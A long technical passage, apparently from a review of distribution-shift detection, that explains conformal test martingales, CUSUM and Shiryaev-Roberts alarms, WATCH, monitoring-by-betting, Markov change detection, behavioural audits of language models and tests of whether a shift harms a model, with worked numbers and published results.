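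These simulations are a hard test because they use only 100 normal observations and just one of many possible scores. In the wine experiments, at least 1,000 reference wines came before the shift, and the martingales usually detected it. A hospital can likewise place a reference sample at the start of the stream. To avoid losing capital on that sample, it can set f(p) = 1, which means not betting, until the first deployment observation arrives. The guarantee still holds because a bettor may skip any round.

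### Drastic shifts that leave the p-values uniform

The score reduces each observation to a single number, so, like any other representation, it can miss some shifts. If a shift leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, independent observations still give uniform p-values, and no betting strategy can detect the shift from them. *Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the score comes from a perfect predictive model.

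Let x and y be jointly normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Given x, y is normal with mean x/2 and variance 0.75, so the ideal prediction for y is x/2. The score is the density of y given x, and a low score means the observation is unusual. For a normal distribution, this density depends only on the size of the error, |y − x/2|.

Suppose the mean of (x, y) moves from (0, 0) to (20, 10) while the variances and the correlation stay the same. The mean of y − x/2 is still 0, because 10 − 20/2 = 0, and its variance is still 0.75. The errors therefore have the same distribution as before, although the new values of x are about 20 standard deviations from the old ones. The same holds for any move of the mean along the line y = x/2.

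Szabadváry simulated this shift and a smaller one, each with 10,000 observations before the change and 10,000 after. The table adds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions as a measure of each shift's size.

| New mean of (x, y) | New mean of y − x/2 | Divergence | Capital after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 2.7 | Grows to more than 10²⁵⁵ |
| (20, 10) | 0 | 200 | Does not grow |

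By this measure, the shift that the martingale missed was 75 times larger than the one it detected.

The missed shift is a pure covariate shift. The distribution of y given x has not changed, so the predictions are as good as before, and prediction intervals keep their width and coverage. Szabadváry suggests that conformal martingales are sensitive to the shifts that disrupt conformal predictions and can be insensitive to others.

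Blind spots can also hide harmful shifts. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Szabadváry, 2026) gives a similar example in which the errors keep their size but change direction. The model's predictions are too high half of the time before the shift and about 98% of the time after it. The capital does not grow, because the score ignores the sign of the error. A martingale based on the signed error would detect this shift quickly.

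In another example, the score was the highest class probability from an MNIST digit classifier with 92.6% accuracy. Szabadváry replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter that had nearly the same score. The martingale behaved as it did for digits, although a digit classifier cannot classify letters correctly. Letters chosen without this matching quickly triggered an alarm. Such a close match is unlikely to occur by chance, but an attacker who knows which score is used could produce one.

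How much of a shift can a given score reveal? If P is the old distribution and T the new one, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(P‖T) = KL between the score distributions + average KL among observations with equal scores.

Only the first part can make the capital grow. In the example with the mean at (20, 10), the first part is 0 and the second, hidden part is 200. The hidden part disappears if the score is the likelihood ratio t(z)/p(z). In that example, ranking by the likelihood ratio is the same as ranking by x, so a martingale that used x as its score would detect the shift immediately.

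Computing the likelihood ratio requires knowing the new distribution in advance. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas propose learning from earlier p-values which scores have become more common and reordering the ranks to match. This helps the bettor use the information in a score, but it cannot recover information that the score discards. For example, if the starting score were |y − x/2|, the shift to (20, 10) would still go undetected.

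A practical remedy is to run two martingales, one with a score based on prediction errors and one with a score based on the distance between a new input and the reference data. To keep the total probability of a false alarm at 5%, each needs a threshold of 40 instead of 20. Under a strong shift, a martingale grows exponentially, so it takes only a few more observations to reach the higher threshold. Under a weak shift, it may peak at 30 and then fall, in which case the test misses a shift that a threshold of 20 would have detected.

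## Setting up alarms for continuous monitoring

A conformal martingale limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but this guarantee delays detection in a monitor that runs for years, because the martingale keeps losing capital while nothing changes. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Simple Jumper on a million observations without a shift, and its median final capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Because the Jumper's bets are so cautious, it would then need at least another 9,700 observations to raise an alarm for a shift, however large.

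### Average run length and detection delay

Monitors that run indefinitely usually have a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur. The average run length is the expected number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

A hospital that sees 100 patients a day and sets its monitor's average run length to 36,500 patients should expect about one false alarm a year, and will almost certainly get at least one over ten years. It could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, but accepting occasional false alarms keeps the detection delay from growing with the time before a shift.

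The choice depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If staff only review some recent cases, one false alarm a year is tolerable. If an alarm means permanently withdrawing the model, the stricter guarantee may be worth the slower detection.

### Restarting the bet at every observation

CUSUM (cumulative sum) and the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoid the loss of capital by restarting the bet at every possible change point. In effect, a new bettor with a capital of 1 joins before each observation, and everyone places the same bets in proportion to their capital. If Sₙ is the original bettor's capital after n observations, someone who joined just after observation i has Sₙ/Sᵢ. A bettor who joined shortly before the shift has lost almost nothing by the time it happens.

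CUSUM tracks the richest bettor and Shiryaev-Roberts tracks the total:

γₙ = max over i < n of Sₙ/Sᵢ, and ψₙ = sum over i < n of Sₙ/Sᵢ.

Nobody has to keep separate accounts for all the bettors. If mₙ = Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁ is the multiplier from the latest bet, then

γₙ = mₙ × max(γₙ₋₁, 1) and ψₙ = mₙ × (ψₙ₋₁ + 1),

with both starting at 0. The table shows four ordinary observations and then three unusual ones, with the bet 0.5/√p.

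| p-value | Multiplier | Original capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 127 |

After four ordinary observations, the original bettor has lost three quarters of the starting capital. CUSUM ends at 39.5, the same value as if the bet had started with the first unusual observation.

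However, the same threshold c usually gives CUSUM a much longer average run length than Shiryaev-Roberts. If Shiryaev-Roberts raises an alarm when ψₙ reaches c, its average run length is at least c because the game is fair. Each observation brings in one new unit of capital, and without a shift the bettors' total capital equals, on average, the amount brought in. For the total to reach c, the bettors must therefore have brought in at least c units on average, which takes an average of at least c observations. CUSUM uses only the richest bettor's capital, which never exceeds the total, so its average run length is also at least c.

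A high threshold delays the alarm only slightly if the shift is strong. Suppose the statistic grows by 20% per observation after the shift. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 36,500 then delays the alarm by about 20 observations, or a fifth of a day in the hospital with 100 patients a day. If the statistic grows by only 1% per observation, the extra delay is about 360 observations.

### Deciding when to retrain

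In Vovk and colleagues' wine experiments, restarting the bets made little difference after 1,000 observations without a shift. With a neural network's signed error as the score, the median delay was 55 red wines with the plain martingale, 55 with CUSUM (at a threshold of 10,000) and 51 with Shiryaev-Roberts (at a threshold of a million). Restarting helps more when the shift comes later, because the plain martingale's capital keeps shrinking in the meantime.

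For this reason, the proposed rule for retraining combines a plain martingale with a restarting procedure. The developer chooses a target lifespan for the model, for example a million observations, and proceeds as follows:

1. Split the training data into three parts. For each part, train a model on the other two and run a conformal martingale on the part left out, followed by the new data.
2. Run the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure on each of the three martingales.
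3. Retrain when two of the three martingales reach 100, or when two of the three Shiryaev-Roberts statistics reach a million.

The three extra models serve only for monitoring. Users receive predictions from a model trained on all the data.

Under this rule, the date of retraining is hard to predict even if the distribution doesn't shift, and the average run length is a poor guide to when the next false alarm will come. Over 100,000 simulated streams without a shift, a single Shiryaev-Roberts statistic took an average of 1.125 million observations to reach a value of one million, but the median was 0.78 million, and a quarter of the streams reached that value within 320,000 observations.

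Developers who need to plan ahead can fix the retraining date and retrain earlier only if there is strong evidence of a shift. This version uses CUSUM, with a threshold set by simulation. For a lifespan of a million observations, a threshold of 400,000 keeps the false alarm probability of a single CUSUM statistic below 1%. The probability that the whole scheme retrains early without a shift is then at most 3%.

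Both versions are weak at detecting a change that comes after a few thousand observations. By then, the plain martingales have lost much of their capital, while the thresholds for the restarting procedures are still very high for a recent change. Vovk and colleagues suggest a CUSUM threshold that rises with time, for example 4n after n observations. In their calculation, this rule does better than the plain martingale after about 900 observations, and the constant threshold of 400,000 does better still after 100,000.

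A program that computes Sₙ first and then divides will fail shortly before the 200,000th observation, when the capital becomes too small for the computer to represent. The recursions avoid this because they need only the latest multiplier.

### WATCH: ignoring shifts the model can handle

Even with restarts, an ordinary conformal martingale may raise an alarm when the model works as well as before, for example if a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose sepsis risk is easy to predict. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor that adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only if the adaptation fails or the relation between inputs and labels changes. Its main martingale uses prediction errors, so it needs labels.

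The adaptation changes how the conformal p-value counts earlier observations. An ordinary p-value gives all of them the same weight. WATCH weights each one by an estimate of the density ratio r(x), which says how much more common inputs like x have become:

pₙ = Σ wᵢ × (1 if sᵢ > sₙ, τₙ if sᵢ = sₙ, 0 otherwise), where wᵢ = r(xᵢ) / Σ r(xⱼ).

Suppose half of the reference patients are young and have small prediction errors, and the other half are old and have large ones. In deployment, 90% of patients are young. A new patient has a larger error than all the young reference patients and a smaller one than all the old ones. The ordinary p-value is about 0.5. Weighting young patients by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and old ones by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 lowers it to about 0.1, which is correct because only the old patients, a tenth of those in deployment, have errors that large.

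WATCH runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs, with the distance to the nearest training example as its score. When its capital passes a set level, WATCH starts to estimate the density ratio with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, and the main martingale switches to weighted p-values. The pair also helps to diagnose the shift:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
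|---|---|---|
| Rises | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights have absorbed |
| Rises | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Stays low | Alarm | Concept shift |

If the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, both martingales can rise, and a reader using the table would wrongly attribute the alarm to covariate shift alone.

The theory gives the same two kinds of guarantee as for ordinary martingales: a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm and, with Shiryaev-Roberts, a minimum average run length. A false alarm here means an alarm raised when the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the estimated density ratio is correct. The first four versions of the paper omitted the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The corrected version gives a three-observation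 counterexample in which a bettor can expect to gain 8.3% on one bet without any shift. Independent observations under covariate shift satisfy the condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

A second gap, which matters more in practice, is that the proof does not apply to a fixed comparison set. To save computation, WATCH stops adding observations to the comparison set once it starts adapting. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that drawing a fresh comparison set for every observation would restore the guarantee.

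Their main test of adaptation used a US survey of medical spending. After 500 of 3,000 observations, they shifted the sample towards younger and better-educated people. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so the shift was harmless. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. The weighted intervals also became narrower. Results were similar on data about bicycle rentals and superconductors.

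They then changed the relation between inputs and labels and compared WATCH with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which directly tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the true value. The table gives the average delay.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit on ever | Error tracking, 1% limit on ever | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Error tracking, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
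| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

When both methods had to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH detected shifts three to five times faster than the other method. When they had to meet a target average run length instead, WATCH was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Its computation took less than a second per run, compared with 82 to 216 seconds for the other method. Ordinary conformal martingales had almost the same delays as WATCH, so WATCH's ability to ignore mild shifts did not noticeably slow detection here.

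On CIFAR-10 photographs, a slight change in brightness set off the ordinary martingale but not WATCH, which raised an alarm only when the change was severe. Over all types of mild corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale. These results probably overstate how well WATCH would work in practice, because Prinster and colleagues mixed some corrupted images into the data from before the change to improve the weights, and a monitor in use would not have such images in advance.

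A badly estimated density ratio can make WATCH raise an alarm even if the model still predicts well. In a simulated example, no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones, so logistic regression gave poor weights. The prediction intervals became too wide and WATCH raised an alarm. With a small neural network as the classifier, WATCH adapted to the same shift and raised none. An alarm can therefore mean that the classifier is too simple or has not yet been trained on enough new data. WATCH also deliberately lowers the p-value when one new observation gets so much weight that its prediction interval would have to include every possible label. This speeds up alarms for inputs unlike any in the reference data, but it departs from the theory.

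### Monitoring-by-betting: relearning what has changed

All the martingales so far need a nonconformity score chosen in advance. For text and images this is a difficult choice. A score aimed at one kind of change can miss every other, and a general one, such as the distance from the average embedding, tends to react slowly. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor relearn the direction of change as data arrive. It needs a calibration set of m observations from before the change, and repeats these steps:

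1. Guess when the change happened, by finding the split of the stream so far that best separates the average embedding before it from the average after it.
2. Train a classifier f to tell the observations before the split from those after it. Its output lies between 0 and 1.
3. When the next observation x arrives, compute r = f(x) − (average of f over the calibration set).
4. Update the total capital to M = (1 + previous M) × (1 + r/2), and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

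If the classifier gives the new observation 0.8 and the calibration observations 0.4 on average, then r = 0.4 and the multiplier is 1.2. Step 4 is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion. If the distribution hasn't changed, the classifier has learned only noise, so on average it should score new observations no higher than the calibration observations, and the bets should gain nothing.

The calibration average is an estimate of the unknown true average of f before the change. If it is too low by 0.02, which is quite possible with 30 observations, every bet has an expected gain of 1% even without a shift. This hardly matters over 50 observations, but over 300 it would multiply a bettor's expected capital by 20. The error varies as the classifier changes, but a longer average run length still requires a larger calibration set.

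The guarantee is therefore asymptotic. As m goes to infinity, the average run length is at least the threshold. The proof requires independent observations and a classifier not trained on the calibration set, and it does not establish how large m must be. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated streams without a change, with m between 10 and 1,000. The average run length exceeded the target in every setting except m = 10 with a target of 10,000. They used m = 30 in all their main experiments.

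#### Embeddings or concepts

The classifier can use either embeddings or answers to yes/no questions proposed by a language model. To write the questions, the language model first lists key phrases for each past observation. The monitor groups the phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The language model turns these topics into questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and answers them for every observation. The monitor keeps the questions that best indicate a change, up to a maximum of four.

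Zhou and colleagues also tried an ensemble, which averages the capital of the embedding monitor and the concept monitor. The average keeps the guarantee. For comparison, they ran Shiryaev-Roberts on conformal martingales with fixed scores. One score was the distance from the average embedding, and others measured similarity to a written description of either the true shift or an unrelated one. They ranked the monitors by average delay on four streams:

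| Stream | Change | Fastest monitors | Fixed conformal monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Concepts, then the ensemble | Slower |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then concepts | Best one close to the embedding monitor |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble and concepts, with embeddings close behind | Much slower |
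| Clinical notes | Update of an AI scribe | Ensemble and embeddings | Much slower |

The concept monitor worked best when one nameable thing had changed. In the review stream, it was only slightly slower to detect the shift than a monitor given the shift's true direction in advance. A written description of the true shift did not help the fixed monitor much there, so a developer who can name the likely change may still struggle to express it as a direction in embedding space.

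The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, who edit drafts written by an AI scribe. Each observation was the set of edits to one draft. The vendor had updated the scribe's model without explaining the changes. The update changed the whole structure of the drafts, and embeddings detected this faster than any small set of questions. But the questions were more useful to the staff, because they showed that the alarm was caused by an improvement. Doctors now had to remove unnecessary material less often, which matched what the rheumatologists reported.

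The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive monitors. The fixed monitors used 15 of the 30 calibration observations to define the score and the other 15 to start the stream, then received only 50 to 100 more normal observations before the change. With so little normal data, their evidence weakens quickly after a shift.

The concept monitor also has practical drawbacks. Running it with the small language model GPT-4.1 mini cost between $1.64 and $13.59 for a typical stream of a few hundred observations. To save money, Zhou and colleagues did not run it on streams without a change, and instead inferred its false alarm control from that of the other monitors, which use the same betting code. The language model also has to answer the questions in the same way throughout. If its provider updates it without notice, the monitor may raise an alarm because the model's answers changed, even though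 the data did not.

### Streams in which each observation depends on the last

None of the methods above allows for dependence between successive observations, such as sensor readings. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh, 2025) develops a version of CUSUM for Markov processes, in which each observation depends on the one before it. The method looks for a change in this dependence, p(y | x), where x is one observation and y is the next.

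A neural network learns the score function of p(y | x) with respect to y from pairs of successive observations. From the score function, the monitor computes the Hyvärinen score,

H(y, x) = ½ ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖² + Δ log p(y | x),

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to y. Unlike a likelihood, this number does not require a density that integrates to 1, which is hard to compute for high-dimensional data. The monitor needs one model of the process before the change and another of the process after it. The evidence from each observation is s = H(before) − H(after).

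A simple case shows what s measures. Suppose both models predict a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean a before the change and b after it. Then s = ½[(y − a)² − (y − b)²], so s is positive when the new model predicts the observation better. On average, s is negative before the change and positive after it, and its size depends on the Fisher divergence between the two models. CUSUM adds up the evidence and starts again from zero whenever the sum becomes negative:

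Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁, 0) + sₙ.

Chen and colleagues capped each sₙ at a maximum size M so that no single reading could cause an alarm. They proved that, with this cap, the average run length grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only about linearly. In their simulation, M was 600, and raising the threshold by 1,700 multiplied the lower bound on the average run length by ten. Each observation can contribute up to 600 toward the threshold, so this increase can delay detection by as few as three observations.

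The bound depends on how quickly the influence of the process's past fades, which is rarely known. Chen and colleagues chose a value by hand that agreed with their simulations, so a user could not rely on the bound to set a threshold for a new process. A greater limitation is that the monitor needs a model of the process after the change. It suits known faults, such as a type of engine failure with past recordings, but may not respond to a change nobody has recorded.

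The monitor was tested on motion-capture data with 93 joint angles per frame, in which a person switched from running to basketball, from running to jumping or from basketball to jumping. It detected all three changes with the same threshold. But in the switch from basketball to jumping, the average evidence stayed slightly negative after the change because the movements are so similar. The summed evidence crossed the threshold only because the evidence had become more variable. The theory does not guarantee an alarm in such a case, and three sequences are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

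### Auditing a language model's behaviour

A company that keeps fine-tuning a language model, or a regulator that has certified one, may want to know whether its behaviour has changed. In this case the reference is another model, which the auditor can query at will. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both the original model and the current one. A scoring program rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If b is the rating of the original model's answer and b′ that of the current one's, the bettor's capital is multiplied by

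(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to make the capital grow, and ε is a tolerance for small changes.

With ε = 0, the test checks for any change in the distribution of ratings. If there is none, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the game is fair. A positive ε allows the averages to differ by up to ε for any permitted network. The numerator is then at most 1 + ε on average, which never exceeds e^ε, so the bettor still cannot expect to gain. Because the original model supplies a fresh comparison for every prompt, the test needs no calibration set, and the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm holds exactly. The test requires access only to the two models' answers.

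Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. With alpha at 0.05 and ε = 0, the test detected almost 80% of cases within 2,000 prompts, even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. Versions that had changed more needed fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts, although with 24 repetitions per model that is at most one false alarm each.

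The audit detects only changes in the behaviour that the program rates. A model that became less truthful but no more toxic could pass a toxicity audit indefinitely. The test also has no restarts, so if a provider replaced the model after months of unchanged behaviour, the bettor might have to win back the capital lost in the meantime before the test could raise an alarm.

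## Judging whether a detected shift harms the model

With enough data, a test will detect any fixed difference between two distributions, however small. If the average of one feature shifts by 0.01 standard deviations, a comparison of means with 157,000 observations per sample detects the change 80% of the time. A busy website collects that many in a day, but few models would perform noticeably worse after such a small shift.

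The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data in which each of two classes forms a round cluster. In one example, the clusters are far apart and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The error rate of the best classifier for the original mix rises only from about 2% to 3%. In another example, the clusters overlap, the share of class 1 rises from 25% to 75%, and the error rate doubles from 13% to 26%. They also trained a small network on clean MNIST images and tested it on images in which they had blurred the digit, added a zigzag line or moved the digit. Moving the digit looks least damaging to a person, but it was the only change that consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of ten percentage points.

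### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Suppose each input has one correct label, the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, and M is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The error rate is then the probability of M, and a shift changes it by

q(M) − p(M),

where p(M) and q(M) are the shares of reference and deployment inputs that fall in M. Nguyen and colleagues use this relation to explain why monitors of a model's features cannot track harm perfectly. A hospital could exchange all its patients outside M for very different ones, also outside M, without changing the error rate. But if the share of patients in M grows from 5% to 15%, the error rate triples.

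Without labels, we don't know which deployment inputs belong to M. We can estimate this well from labelled reference data for similar inputs, but not for X-rays unlike any seen before, which the model might classify all correctly or all incorrectly.

The relation between inputs and labels can also change while the inputs stay the same, for example if a new guideline redefines pneumonia. No label-free monitor can detect such a change, as with the relabeled cats and dogs. Label-free methods must therefore assume that the relation is fixed, and most also assume something about where the model makes errors.

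### Labelling the most typical new inputs

A hospital that can label only a few inputs has to choose which ones. In the 2019 conference version of *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues suggested the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the deployment data. An expert labels them, and the hospital compares these labels with the model's predictions. If the model's accuracy on these inputs is below a level the hospital has chosen, the shift is probably harmful.

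Labeling the examples that a domain classifier picks out as shifted, rather than a random sample, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to tell whether the shift harms the model. Suppose a tenth of the X-rays come from a new scanner, and the model gets 40% of them wrong but only 5% of the others. The overall error rate is 8.5%, so a random sample of 100 X-rays would contain eight or nine errors on average, which is hard to tell from the five expected without a shift. If the domain classifier picks 100 X-rays from the new scanner, the model will get about 40 of them wrong.

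The overall error rate also depends on how common such X-rays are, so the 40% is not an estimate of it. Unusual inputs are often difficult, so accuracy on them can be low even if nothing has changed. The heuristic has no guaranteed false alarm rate. It also depends on an earlier alarm, so a hospital that monitors only inputs would have no reason to request labels after a change like the new guideline.

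### Replacing "identical" with "close enough"

Closeness tests allow for small differences. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most ε, where an ordinary two-sample test requires a distance of zero. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* measures the distance with a normalised MMD. For a Gaussian kernel it is

NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − a − b),

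where a and b are the average similarities of points within each distribution. If MMD² is 0.1 and both averages are 0.5, the result is 0.033. If both averages are 0.9, it is 0.045. The paper rescales MMD in this way because its experiments showed that the same MMD² is easier to detect between concentrated distributions than between spread-out ones.

The test sets its threshold using a normal approximation. At alpha = 0.05, it raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds ε by more than 1.645 standard errors. A permutation test cannot supply this threshold, because shuffling the samples simulates identical distributions, while this null hypothesis allows them to differ by up to ε. Collecting more data therefore no longer leads to alarms about differences smaller than ε.

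The user can set ε to the distance between two datasets on which the model is known to work acceptably, such as a hospital's records from two different years. Without such a pair, the user can add noise to the reference data and set ε to the distance between the original and noisy data at the highest noise level that still seems negligible.

In experiments where the true distance was 0.01 above the tolerance, the normalised test's average power was between 0.951 and 0.984, which was 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points higher than plain MMD's. The paper also ranks four variants of the ImageNet photograph collection by distance and reports that the ranking agrees with a classifier's loss of accuracy. This evidence is doubtful because the paper gives a loss of 75 percentage points for ImageNet-V2, whereas that dataset's creators measured losses of about 11 to 14 points for a range of classifiers.

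A more basic problem is that MMD has no fixed relation to accuracy. Of two shifts with the same MMD, one can move inputs into M while the other does not. A tolerance set from one harmless shift is therefore a good guide only if later shifts are of a similar kind.

A closeness test that raises no alarm does not establish that the distributions are close. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, therefore developed equivalence tests for whole distributions, with the null hypothesis that the MMD is at least a threshold θ. A hospital would need this kind of test to show that a model is still operating on familiar data.

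One version of the equivalence test uses the triangle inequality, by which the true distance between two distributions cannot exceed the observed distance plus the sampling error of each sample. Bootstrapping gives an estimate of how large the two errors could plausibly be together, and the distributions count as equivalent if the observed distance plus this estimate is below θ. For example, with an observed MMD of 0.12, an error estimate of 0.13 and θ = 0.30, the sum is 0.25, so the distributions count as equivalent.

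Showing that the MMD is below a chosen margin θ takes a lot of data. Suppose the average similarity within each distribution is 0.5 and each sample has 200 observations. Sampling error alone then produces an observed MMD of about 0.07 and an allowance of about 0.10 or more, so the test can rarely establish equivalence for a margin below 0.17, even if nothing has changed. With a hundred times as much data, this limit falls to about 0.017. Another version of the test uses a normal approximation and has more power, but it can declare equivalence too often when θ is small.

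Liu and Gandy also suggest setting θ to the smallest margin at which the test has a given power. That margin depends on what can be established from the sample, not on how large a shift the model can tolerate.

### Models trained to disagree

Disagreement between models can suggest where the deployed model is wrong. If several models fit the reference data equally well but give different answers on new inputs, the reference data do not determine the answers for those inputs, and the deployed model may be mistaken.

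Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. Given n unlabelled deployment inputs, it takes these steps:

1. Train a new model of the same type as the deployed one. It should predict the labels of the training data correctly but contradict the deployed model on the new inputs.
2. Set aside the inputs on which the two models disagree, and train another model to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Stop after five models at most.
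3. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the n inputs on which at least one new model disagreed.
4. Do the same with n held-out reference inputs, 100 times. Raise an alarm if the rate for the deployment inputs is higher than 95% of these rates.

Each of the n new inputs gets a weight of 1/(n + 1) in training, so disagreeing on all of them counts for slightly less than getting one more training example right. With 50 inputs, it counts for 50/51. Training stops if performance on held-out reference data falls by more than 5%.

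The comparison in step 4 is needed because a flexible model can learn to disagree with another on almost any small set of inputs. After too much training, the new models disagreed on nearly every input in both samples. A variant of the test computes entropy, a measure of the models' average uncertainty about each input, and uses a KS test to compare the entropies of the two samples.

Detectron needs the original training data and several rounds of training for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both with a monitor called D3M. The last layer of its network produces a normal distribution over each class score instead of a single value. To check a batch, D3M draws a set of scores for every input, converts them to class probabilities and draws a random label from them. It repeats this many times, computes how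 often each set of labels differs from the model's ordinary predictions, and keeps the highest rate. If the highest rate for a batch of 50 patients is 12%, and the highest rate stays below 10% in 95% of reference batches, D3M raises an alarm at alpha = 0.05.

D3M draws labels at random, so an input with a top predicted probability of 0.6 produces far more disagreement than one with 0.99. D3M therefore responds largely to the model's uncertainty, so a shift that makes the model confidently wrong would be hard to detect.

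The table gives power on three shifts that lower accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is the newer set of photographs that imitates CIFAR-10. The tissue slides and heart disease records come from hospitals that are not in the training data.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 inputs | Tissue slides, 10 inputs | Tissue slides, 50 inputs | Heart disease, 10 inputs | Heart disease, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
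| Black-box shift detection | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| D3M | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

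Detectron has a large advantage with so few inputs. The deep-kernel test of Liu and colleagues needed about a thousand images per sample to reach a power of 0.744 on CIFAR-10.1. The figures for D3M are harder to compare because its stated significance level is 0.10, while the results it is compared with match those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 0.05. D3M's power also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for 50 heart disease patients.

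High power on three harmful shifts does not show that a test ignores harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. On CIFAR images, the deployed model was more accurate on the inputs that remained after several rounds of disagreement, so the inputs set aside early tended to be the ones it got wrong.

The D3M study includes a more direct check, using hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. When the model was trained on admissions before 2018 and used on later ones, its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and used on other age groups, its performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives. The study also proves that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but the proof relies on assumptions about the shift and the true labels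 that a hospital could not check without labels.

### A flaw in the training objective

The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so a network cannot learn from it directly, and Detectron trains on a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved that this loss is inconsistent for more than two classes, meaning that minimising it may not maximise disagreement even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

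Suppose there are five classes, the deployed model predicts class y for some input, and similar inputs are common enough in the new data that disagreement is worth twice as much as agreement. The new model should then disagree. But Detectron's loss favors spreading probability evenly over the other four classes, so it is lowest when y has a probability of 1/3 and each of the others has 1/6. The new model's prediction is therefore still y. With K classes, this happens whenever agreement is worth less than disagreement but more than 1/(K − 1) of it. With two classes that range is empty, so the loss is sound.

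Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − P(y)), where P(y) is the new model's probability for y. The loss penalises only the probability of y, so if P(y) is 1/3, the new model can put the remaining 2/3 on a single other class and disagree. But the loss is just as low if the model spreads the 2/3 evenly over the other classes and keeps answering y. They give a proof that the new objective is consistent for any number of classes, but because of this example, the experiments are better evidence for the objective than the proof is.

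In a rerun of Detectron on the heart disease records with five levels of severity, the new loss raised the AUROC for detecting the shift from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. The heart disease and tissue results in the table come from tasks with only two classes, for which the old and new losses are equivalent.

### Detectable, relevant and harmful changes in chest X-rays

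Badea and colleagues call a shift detectable if a test can find it, task-relevant if it changes the information that the model's outputs depend on, and harmful if it worsens a stated measure of performance. Their feature test detected artificial shifts that could not affect any prediction.

The feature test probably responded mostly to changes that were irrelevant to the task. For the typical image change, such as blur or altered brightness, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that had no effect on the five disease scores.

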